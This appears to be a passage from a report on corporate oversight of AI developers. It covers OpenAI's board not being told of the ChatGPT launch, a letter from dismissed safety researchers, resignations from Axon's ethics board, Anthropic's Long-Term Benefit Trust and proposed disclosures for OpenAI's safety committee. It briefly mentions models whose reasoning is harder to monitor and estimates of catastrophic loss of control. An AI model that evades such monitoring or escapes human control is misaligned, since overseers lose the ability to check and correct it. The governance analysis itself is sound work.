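OpenAI had a similar problem before the committee existed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 (he returned within days), said in a podcast in May 2024 that managers had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, replied that an outside review had found that product safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. This does not contradict her account of the launch.

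A possible innocent explanation is that managers thought ChatGPT too minor to bring to the board. It was a chat interface for a model closely related to ones that developers could already use, and hardly anyone expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

None of the indicators based on directors' own behaviour would have revealed this. Directors who attended every meeting, read every page and asked excellent questions still could not have objected to a launch they had never heard of. Planted errors would not have helped either, because testers put them in files that members receive. Access to information therefore needs a separate check. An outside auditor could list a company's launches and serious incidents and find out when the board first heard of each.

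There were other allegations of this kind. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that the jury in Musk's lawsuit heard from another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and from a governance expert who discussed a claim that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a safety review. Musk's case depended on such failures, so the testimony deserves some caution.

The chair's new right to information only partly solves the problem. Kolter receives what managers send to the company's directors, so if managers send the directors nothing about a test or a launch, the right won't help him learn about it.

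### A letter from three dismissed employees

Employees can also get information to a committee by going around their managers. In autumn 2026, three safety researchers wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies a week after the company dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

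The three deny leaking information about a new model design to the press. They say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, at a time when the company was still writing the rules. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email after the IT department failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and cannot by itself settle whether the dismissals were justified.

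The letter asks OpenAI to:

- go ahead with its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company
- stop developing models in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor
- protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with clear rules for it.

The letter is useful to an outsider because it establishes what the committee was told. The members could no longer claim to be unaware of a possible problem with the people who are supposed to bring them bad news. An evaluator could look for follow-up, such as interviews with remaining staff, a request for the dismissal files, or a reply that gives reasons.

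Part of the letter's first request has since been met. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR and three other organisations as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Altman promised that access before the dismissals, so the programme is not evidence that the committee acted on the letter.

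### Resignations at Axon

Members who think they are being ignored can resign. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could only advise. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Shortly afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

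The board's scrutiny was genuine, since its members had examined the question and objected, but they lacked the power to change the outcome. Before the announcement, an outsider would have had good reason to think they had that power, because Axon had accepted their advice on facial recognition. The drone vote was a better test because the company's leadership badly wanted the product.

Members give up more by resigning than by casting a dissenting vote, and the public usually hears about it. A group resignation with stated reasons is therefore hard to dismiss as being for show. But group resignations are rare and come late, and they remove the people who were paying attention. A single member may leave for an ordinary reason, such as a new job. The absence of resignations is even less informative, because members may stay out of loyalty, for the prestige, or because they think they can do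 more good inside.

It would help if any member who leaves OpenAI's committee sent the attorneys general a confidential explanation, so that members would not have to choose between silence and a public quarrel.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's committee can itself stop a release, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to choose the people who oversee the company. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described five trustees with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The company would also have to notify the trustees of certain major actions.

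This makes some of the trust's work easier to check. Outsiders can see when it appoints a director and what that person has done before. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. If it had left its board seats empty for years, that would have been good evidence of passivity.

An outsider can learn little from the appointments about scrutiny of individual models. To judge that, the outsider would have to study the directors and find out whether the trustees ever questioned the directors they had chosen. The attendance rule for listed companies would not cover the trustees, because they are not directors.

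The trust's power was also limited because, under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Trustees who know this might hesitate to appoint someone investors would strongly oppose. If they did, the public record would contain only a list of directors acceptable to investors.

### What companies could disclose

When he joined OpenAI's committee, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. If he is roughly right, nobody can wait for the worst results before judging an overseer, so most of the evidence has to come from behaviour.

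Outsiders currently cannot verify most of what a committee does. The reorganisation agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has proposed that the report cover the committee's powers, resources and decisions. The table combines several of these proposals with the measures for review bodies discussed earlier.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | Case for confidentiality |
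|---|---|---|
| The contract and resolution that define the committee's powers | Whether it can stop internal tests as well as releases | They may describe security procedures |
| Number of meetings, attendance, and days between file and vote | Whether members had time to examine the file | A sudden extra meeting could reveal an incident or a launch |
| Members' other work and business ties | Workload and dependence | Some clients and government duties are private |
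| Staff and budget | Whether anyone helps part-time members with technical files | Named staff could become targets for spies or lobbyists |
| Number of proposals approved, changed, delayed and withdrawn | Whether reviews make a difference | Rivals could work out the release schedule |
| Serious incidents, with the date the committee heard of each | Access to information | Details of unrepaired flaws help attackers, and staff may report less |
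| Requests for information, follow-up and dissent | Whether members examine what they receive | Members may stop speaking freely |
| Results of tests with planted errors | How many faults members catch | Managers could learn what members tend to miss |

The objections in the first five rows are fairly easy to meet. OpenAI could black out security procedures, leave out the names of staff and private clients, and publish the number of meetings and decisions once a year, after any launches those numbers might have revealed. The California Attorney General is already entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one outsider can see its terms.

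Incidents are harder to disclose, because a full public list could endanger other companies if it described flaws that nobody had fixed yet. OpenAI could still publish how many serious incidents occurred and how long the committee typically waited to hear about them.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for members' questions and objections. An outside examiner could read the full record in confidence and publish only conclusions. The examiner could also run the planted-error tests and release results pooled over several years.

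The California Attorney General's office could appoint such an examiner, but the 2025 memorandum does not give it all the access and funding it would need. The office is entitled to meet members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter, but the memorandum does not mention meetings with the Safety and Security Committee. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control. Extending both provisions to the safety committee would give outsiders an informed judge of its work while keeping the members' discussions private.
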